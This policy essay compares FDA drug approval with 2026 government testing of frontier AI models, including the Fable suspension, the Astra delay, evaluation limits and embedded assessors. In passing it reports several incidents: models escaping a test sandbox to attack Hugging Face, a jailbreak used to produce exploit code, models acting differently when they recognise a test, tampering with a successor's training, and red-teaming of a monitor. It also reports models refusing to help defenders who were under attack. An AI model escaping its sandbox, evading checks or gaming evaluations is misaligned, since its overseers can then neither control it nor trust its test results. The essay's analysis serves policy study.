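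That was less than four months after the announcement, but more than six years after the original approval. Nearly all the delay came from the trial, which a faster withdrawal procedure does not shorten. Jazz also had less to lose than Makena's maker, because the FDA had approved Zepzelca for another use in October 2025, and that use was unaffected.

*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval are still behind schedule or overdue. These include safety studies of drugs and devices that did not go through accelerated approval.

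### Patients and revenue

Once a drug is on sale, fewer patients want to join a trial in which they might not get it. This is the main practical reason for enrolling patients before approval. Early enrollment is hardest for rare diseases, where a company may need nearly every patient in the country.

Small companies may also need the revenue from a drug to pay for the trial that tests it. Forzinity's maker laid off 30% of its staff after the FDA refused full approval. It had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a priority review voucher, a tradable right to a faster review, which the FDA would award with the approval. A strict rule that the trial must come first could leave such a company without the money to run the trial and produce the evidence.

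Revenue also gives a company a reason to resist withdrawal. If a drug earns $200 million a year in profit, a 30-month dispute is worth $500 million, far more than the legal fees. Even a seven-month dispute is worth about $117 million, so a company that expects to lose still profits by appealing. But companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals, those of Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto. Most withdraw the drug when the FDA asks, perhaps because they will need the agency's goodwill for their next one.

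Regulators can find it harder to refuse patients than companies. Sarepta's Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought the drug would have to raise it to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Dystrophin reached less than 1% of normal in trials, but the agency approved the drug in 2016. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirming the benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that the company was still selling the drug in 2026.

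Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, costs $3.2 million per patient. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys given a placebo improved by 1.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. Parents and patient groups argued that some of the smaller improvements mattered to them, and the FDA gave the drug full approval for patients who could still walk. Several patients later died of liver failure. The FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, but after families protested, it let patients who could walk have it again.

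A failed trial also does not always settle whether a drug works. The liver drug Ocaliva failed its confirmatory trial, but in medical records, patients who took it did better than untreated patients. In 2024 the FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the maker to withdraw the drug, nine years after the original approval. Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval* quotes Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's cancer chief, arguing that the agency should weigh each failed trial individually and explain its decision better. Weighing trials individually can prevent the loss of a useful drug, but it also lets every company with a failed trial argue that its drug should stay on sale.

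Doctors can stop prescribing a drug for a use before the FDA withdraws its approval. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on cancer drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on the market for another. Their use fell soon after the bad trial results. Slow withdrawal therefore does less harm where doctors follow the evidence and have something else to prescribe. Parents of a boy with Duchenne have fewer alternatives and more reason to keep hoping that the trial was wrong.

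## Frontier AI: government testing before release

American AI companies normally decide for themselves when to release a model, but in 2026 the US government tested several models, asked one company to hold a model back, and forced another to withdraw a model already on sale. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which laid out a voluntary review.

### What the order sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the danger that AI models will help people break into computers. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

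A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not set how long the partners should have the model before the public does, so the public might wait another day or another six months.

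A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The delay from a 30-day review depends on when the developer hands over the model. If a company needs 28 days for its own final tests and the government tests the same version at the same time, the review delays the release by two days. If the government starts after the company finishes, the delay is the full 30 days. That would be more than half of the 56 days between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on July 9 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

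Under the order, the NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for models that are good at hacking, and a low threshold would give it early access to more of them.

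The federation proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centers do not depend on AI companies for money, whereas factories hired and paid the Indian pollution auditors. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff.

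### If 30 days pass without an answer

The order does not require the government to reply. If the 30 days pass without a reply, the developer can release the model, whereas a drug maker must still wait if the FDA misses its deadline.

The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and it rules out using the review to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The developer can also decline to take part. On paper, then, the review informs the developer but does not approve the release.

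But the order leaves the government's other legal powers in place. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against two Anthropic models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Export controls have no 30-day limit, and Commerce used them after the models were released. So a company that completes the voluntary review still cannot be sure its model will stay on sale.

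The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials ignored a request or kept a model for 40 days.

### A framework that only participants can read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which sets out the detailed procedure. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. An official told The Next Web that this did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone" (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

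The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. As of September 10, the White House had not released the framework, according to CBS News (2026).

The 30-day limit makes the government's early access fairly predictable and is much shorter than a standard FDA drug review. But the requirements are unclear. A company outside the process cannot find out which models are covered, and even the companies at the briefing had basic questions afterward. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) lists some, including how to approach the government, how long the review would take and who would have access to the models.

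It is also impossible to say how strict the review is. The order calls for measuring how dangerous a model's abilities are, but sets no standard for the safeguards that would make a dangerous model acceptable. Unless the unpublished framework includes such a standard, developers can learn that a model is covered but not what standard to design for.

The White House could publish the testing procedure and keep the test itself classified. There is a good argument for keeping the test secret, because a developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to do badly on them. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that AI companies might try to "game" the benchmarks (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Knowing which office to call or when to expect a reply would not help a developer cheat on a hacking test.

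Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the framework can plan its next release around it, while a smaller rival has to guess. Leaving out open-source developers matters for safety too, because early testing is most valuable for models that can't be recalled after release.

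### Who does the testing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the federal government's main AI testing unit. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

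The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the commerce secretary a consulting role and leaves the NSA to set the threshold, so a developer may deal with one agency's testers while another decides whether its model is covered. In June the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Without them, customers have to rely on the developer's account of what the testers found, which weakens the argument that review increases adoption by earning users' trust.

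Britain's AI Security Institute, set up after an international AI safety summit in 2023, also tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and possible misuse. The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites Britain's *Telegraph*.

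The United States might want to test first to keep a model's abilities secret, or to prevent a foreign institute from delaying an American product. But if British testers see a model only after release, they cannot find a weakness in time to prevent its misuse. Testing in sequence is also slower. If each country took 30 days, testing one after the other would take 60 days, while testing at the same time would take 30. The reversal allows developers to have both countries test at the same time.

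It was still unclear in August whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners under the American framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, to help them find and repair weaknesses in their software. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model of the same class. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

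The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking and block the dangerous ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch.

Before Fable went on sale, the US government, Britain's institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

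Fable's safeguards seem to have mattered more to its public release than the review did. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but only Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, went on general sale. Outside testing may have given Anthropic more confidence in those safeguards, but the company did not need anyone's approval to release the model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

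The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested less capable models and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

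Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable came back on July 1, after 19 days. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

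Fable's return required a government decision, because the government had caused the suspension. The new classifier helped win that decision. But the government's intervention delayed wide use of Fable by 19 days compared with no intervention.

Whether the suspension made people safer is harder to judge. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable, while people who used it to repair software lost a good tool. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which would suggest that the old ones were not badly inadequate. But Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the suspension was a mistake, and outsiders cannot compare the two sides' evidence because the government at first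 gave Anthropic no written details of the danger.

The suspension also shows that voluntary testing gives developers little assurance. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the government still suspended the model three days after it went on sale.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

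OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26. It sent the government a list of customers it wanted to add and got feedback, but its executives could not explain how officials made their choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees to expect a couple of weeks.

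Officials disagreed about what had happened. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. But after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. A company could conclude from this reply that it was free to ignore the request, but it might hesitate because the same government had just taken Fable off the market.

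The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was late mainly for internal reasons. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice for a week. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to tighten security.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards before such a model is released. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did have these abilities and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also judged the new safeguards good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared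 with 59% for GPT-5.6's top version.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the release was late by "a certain number of weeks" because of the pause and the extra safety work. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. The US government was among a small group of testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release on September 3 and credited the company's own tests and safeguards, but did not discuss what the government's testers found.

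The attack on Hugging Face also shows a limit of any review tied to release. The models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them, and one had never been released. A government tester who received a finished model 30 days before launch would have received it too late to prevent the attack. The order lets developers consult the government about models under development, but only to find out whether the order covers those models.

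When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack, the models refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Cautious safeguards can hinder defenders in this way, and a reviewer who judges a model only by how many hacking requests it refuses could make the problem worse.

### What the release dates show

| Model | What happened | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
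| Claude Fable 5 | Off the market from June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | Commerce Department order |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspended June 12; government cleared some US organizations on June 26 | 14 days for those organizations | Commerce Department order |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview from June 26 to July 9 | 13 days | White House request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late before its September 3 release | Several weeks | OpenAI's own security work and safety policy |

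There is no evidence in any of these cases that government review brought a model out sooner. The interventions with Fable and GPT-5.6 delayed wider access. Astra's delay shows that a company can also delay a release on its own, so removing government review would not always lead to immediate release.

But the Fable and GPT-5.6 reviews were improvised and ended before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence about unclear review than about clear review. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, but without the dates of the handover and Google's planned launch, it is unclear whether testing changed the timing.

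Both improvised delays were shorter than the 30 days the order allows. If officials delayed half of all releases by 16 days each, the average delay would be eight days per release. A fixed 30-day review of every model would delay releases more, unless it ran alongside the companies' own tests. A clearer procedure could therefore be slower on average than the unclear one it replaced.

Supporters of a fixed procedure can answer that an average leaves out the harm caused by surprise. Customers can plan for a model they know will arrive in 30 days, but those who had built products on Fable had to find a substitute overnight. Fear of another withdrawal may also discourage customers from relying on new models at all, though no one has yet measured whether it has.

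### The argument over a fixed procedure

The companies most affected by the interventions asked for clearer rules. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI objected to making the government-approved preview a "long-term default", and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process". Both statements fit the argument that clarity helps developers, but the two companies are large enough to handle a review that might burden a smaller competitor.

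Investors had similar complaints. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios he supported clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government control of releases "hugely bearish". Axios took this to mean that investors might value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products. A clear procedure would address Pincus's objection but not all of Kedrosky's, because even a predictable delay costs money.

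*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether the government should intervene, because regulatory capture could leave only a few models able to pass. If it does intervene, the article argues, companies need a predictable process and must know what standards to meet.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposed the restrictions themselves. He warned that the country would abandon its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation "at our peril". Two security evaluations had found that Chinese models already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If attackers can download a Chinese model with the same abilities, delaying an American one protects people less. The argument is weaker for a model well ahead of anything available elsewhere, because delaying its release by even a few weeks could give defenders time to repair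 their systems first.

A White House spokeswoman defended the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A voluntary review is easy to change as models improve, and the government can learn from early cases before it sets fixed rules. Neither advantage requires keeping the procedure secret.

Critics worry that the rules are both secret and weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the leaked parts of the framework seem to miss many of the main concerns about AI safety. For example, the order's benchmark covers only hacking, although Quartz (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's abilities in biology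 also drew officials' attention.

The companies could supply some of the missing rules. Anthropic complained in June that neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

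By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. If the government had accepted the scale beforehand, it might have asked for a fix without suspending Fable. Officials would at least have had to explain which criterion worried them. But the companies drafting the scale sell or host the models it would apply to, so they have a reason to make it hard to prove that a jailbreak is serious.

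The government has also started to set firmer requirements. A new White House task force announced on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could show reviewers which failures their tests missed, including those that happen before a model is released, like the Hugging Face attack.

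## Can AI evaluations support an approval decision?

The US government's 2026 review of frontier models lets developers release a model regardless of its test results. Some researchers instead want an approval system in which developers would need a regulator's permission to release, or even train, a large new model. To refuse a product fairly, a regulator needs a definite product to test, a widely accepted measure of safety, reviewers who are independent of the company, and the legal power to keep the product off the market or remove it. The FDA has these for drugs, if imperfectly, but all four are in doubt for AI.

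### Licensing models like drugs or aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) works out a licensing scheme in detail, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. It would cover any model whose planned training uses more computation than a set threshold, and would work in four steps:

1. Before training, the company applies for permission. It describes the model, forecasts what it will be able to do, and agrees on safety and security measures that the regulator verifies.
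2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterward.

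The scheme starts before training because anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities, even if the company never releases it. The drawback for developers is that they would learn exactly what a model had to pass only after spending part of its training budget. The most capable models already cost over $100 million to train in 2024.

The proposal cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024, as evidence that certification works. That count leaves out the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because both happened abroad.

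Daniel Carpenter, whose mathematical model supports the idea that approval increases users' confidence, is more doubtful about AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that approval would suit frontier models poorly if governments copied the drug process unchanged. The product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms are. A failure can also spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for a single product. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more workable.

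### A product that keeps changing

A drug company sells the same molecule that it tested, but an AI company can retrain a model after release, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters, and customers can adapt it further. The same underlying model can also pose very different risks with different safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. A regulator would therefore have to approve a model together with its safeguards and permitted uses, which is the purpose of the deployment card. The regulator would then have to decide which later changes need a new review.

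New models also replace old ones quickly. A standard FDA review takes about five times as long as the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If reviewing an AI model took that long, its maker might have several newer ones ready by the time a regulator approved it.

Testing at release can also come too late, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model used internally might, for example, tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

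METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Testing a finished model would not have revealed them. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator already be involved at that stage, but concedes that a company might still use a model internally without permission.

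### What a test result predicts

Like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, an evaluation score is useful only if it predicts what happens in real use. *Certified Safe* lists among its main challenges writing a complete set of requirements for safe release and inventing a reliable experiment for each one.

Tests of ability are more convincing when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor tools or instructions. An approval decision depends heavily on such failures because the developer has to show that the model cannot or will not do something dangerous.

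A review by METR (2026) shows how hard this is. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably disagree with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating research in an important field. So the conclusion was probably right, but a regulator deciding before release would have lacked some of the best evidence for it.

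Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people, and models have improved a great deal since. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behavior. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score makes it look safer than it is.

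AI companies are still finding out how large this problem is. In November 2026 the research group Transluce began a six-week project at OpenAI to examine how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to share its findings with the public as well as the company.

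### A clear pass mark on a weak test

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company prepared to sell a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the drug passed. These criteria were easy to understand and quick to apply, but nobody tested whether the drug was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* retells the story to show what can happen when developers choose their own tests.

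An invented example shows how a weak test affects an AI approval. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe. The test catches 90% of the unsafe models that do not detect that they are being tested, but none of those that do. All 900 safe models pass. The last column shows the factor by which total use could grow before unsafe models did as much harm as they would have with no test. It assumes that every model that passes gets the same amount of use.

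| Unsafe models that recognize the test | Unsafe models that pass | Unsafe share of all that pass | Growth in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.1% | 9.1 times |
| Half | 55 | 5.8% | 1.7 times |
| All | 100 | 10% | Any growth |

A clear pass mark could speed the release of weapons, drugs and frontier AI. But if every unsafe AI model can detect the test and pass it, approved models are no safer than untested ones, and any extra use that approval encourages adds to the harm.

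Supporters of a clear mark can reply that it leads to better tests. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic made a specific claim and showed its evidence. A company that says only that it takes safety seriously gives critics nothing that specific to correct. METR also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning.

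The history of AI benchmarks partly supports this reply. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the scores had stopped improving. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating.

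Researchers could abandon MMLU as soon as it stopped being useful. If a law had set a pass mark of 95% on it, a model could have passed only by cheating, and the regulator might have needed months or years to change the rule. A clear pass mark can therefore improve tests over time only if the regulator can replace the test easily.

### One number for every developer

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). This measure might stay useful for longer. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

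To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model some text and record the probability it gave to each word that came next. (Models work with pieces of words.) They average the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign to get the *loss*, *L*. Perplexity is e^*L*. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid perplexity below a certain number.

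On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI says it wants shared rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September came at "a real competitive cost".

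Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results.

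*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss alone would have treated them the same. It would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

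A developer could also make a model look weaker than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, but could still be extremely capable.

A developer would not need to go that far, as an example with cruder numbers shows. Suppose the rule requires a perplexity of at least 4.2, and a model's true perplexity is 4. The developer trains the model to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the words in the test. Its measured perplexity rises to about 4.5, which satisfies the rule, while its other abilities stay much the same.

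Auditors would catch a trick like that if they could read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that a company might make for good reasons, such as a new way of splitting text into pieces or training a model to predict several words at once. These changes would also affect the score, and it may be unclear whether the company was cheating. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is a definite number.

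The two companies disagree less than it may seem. Pachocki's proposal allows measurements other than perplexity, and he admits that it does not account for advances outside pretraining. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect people to notice the worst gaming of the limit and amend the standard.

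Larsen and colleagues also identify a risk that better auditing would not remove. While a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding more efficient training methods without using them. If the limit then ends suddenly, a company could apply all of these methods at once, and its models could improve very quickly. They would therefore restrict research into training efficiency as well.

### Assessors inside the companies

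Under any of these rules, someone outside the company must check the facts. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine that information and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess.

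METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the nonprofit accepts no payment for its risk assessments, unlike the Indian pollution auditors, but that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR still needs that access to do the assessments, and no law requires the companies to provide it.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed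 most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to say that evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning. A regulator with a legal right to see the full evidence could check it, though the public might still be unable to.

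On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. The company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They have the right to explain publicly the limits on their work.

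Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

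Assessors who follow a model through training might make the final review quicker because they would already understand the model, but it is too early to tell whether they do. They can also find problems early enough for the company to fix them, though the company still decides whether to release the model.

### Who has to act to stop a model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to test and document each system before selling it, though most developers check their own compliance. A system that follows the official technical standards is presumed to meet the law, so those standards would clarify what developers must do.

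The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties. It gave the lack of standards as a main reason, along with delays in issuing guidance and appointing national authorities. Under its proposal, the duties would start soon after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final amendment dropped that condition and made those the start dates. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the first of the duties would have applied. The Commission was also trying to cut costs for business, so it might have sought some delay even if the standards had been ready.

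Unclear FDA requirements delay new devices, but the missing European standards delayed safety duties instead, because companies could already sell their systems.

California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to approve or refuse a model.

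*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach because lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Disclosure is a reasonable use of evaluations that are too weak to support an approval, as long as somebody checks what the companies disclose. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to check.

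Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

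| Rule or proposal | If no reviewer acts | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | The drug waits | The FDA |
| *Certified Safe* | The model waits, starting before training | A new regulator |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | The developer can sell after the required checks, usually its own | National authorities, after sale |
| SB 53 | The model goes ahead | Nobody under this law |
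| Anthropic's draft bill | The model goes ahead | A court, at the government's request |

A high legal bar protects developers from mistaken orders, since officials would have to show a judge their evidence. But the word "imminent" could exclude serious dangers. If a model helped someone plan an attack that would take a year to prepare, the government might have good evidence of the danger long before it could call the attack imminent.

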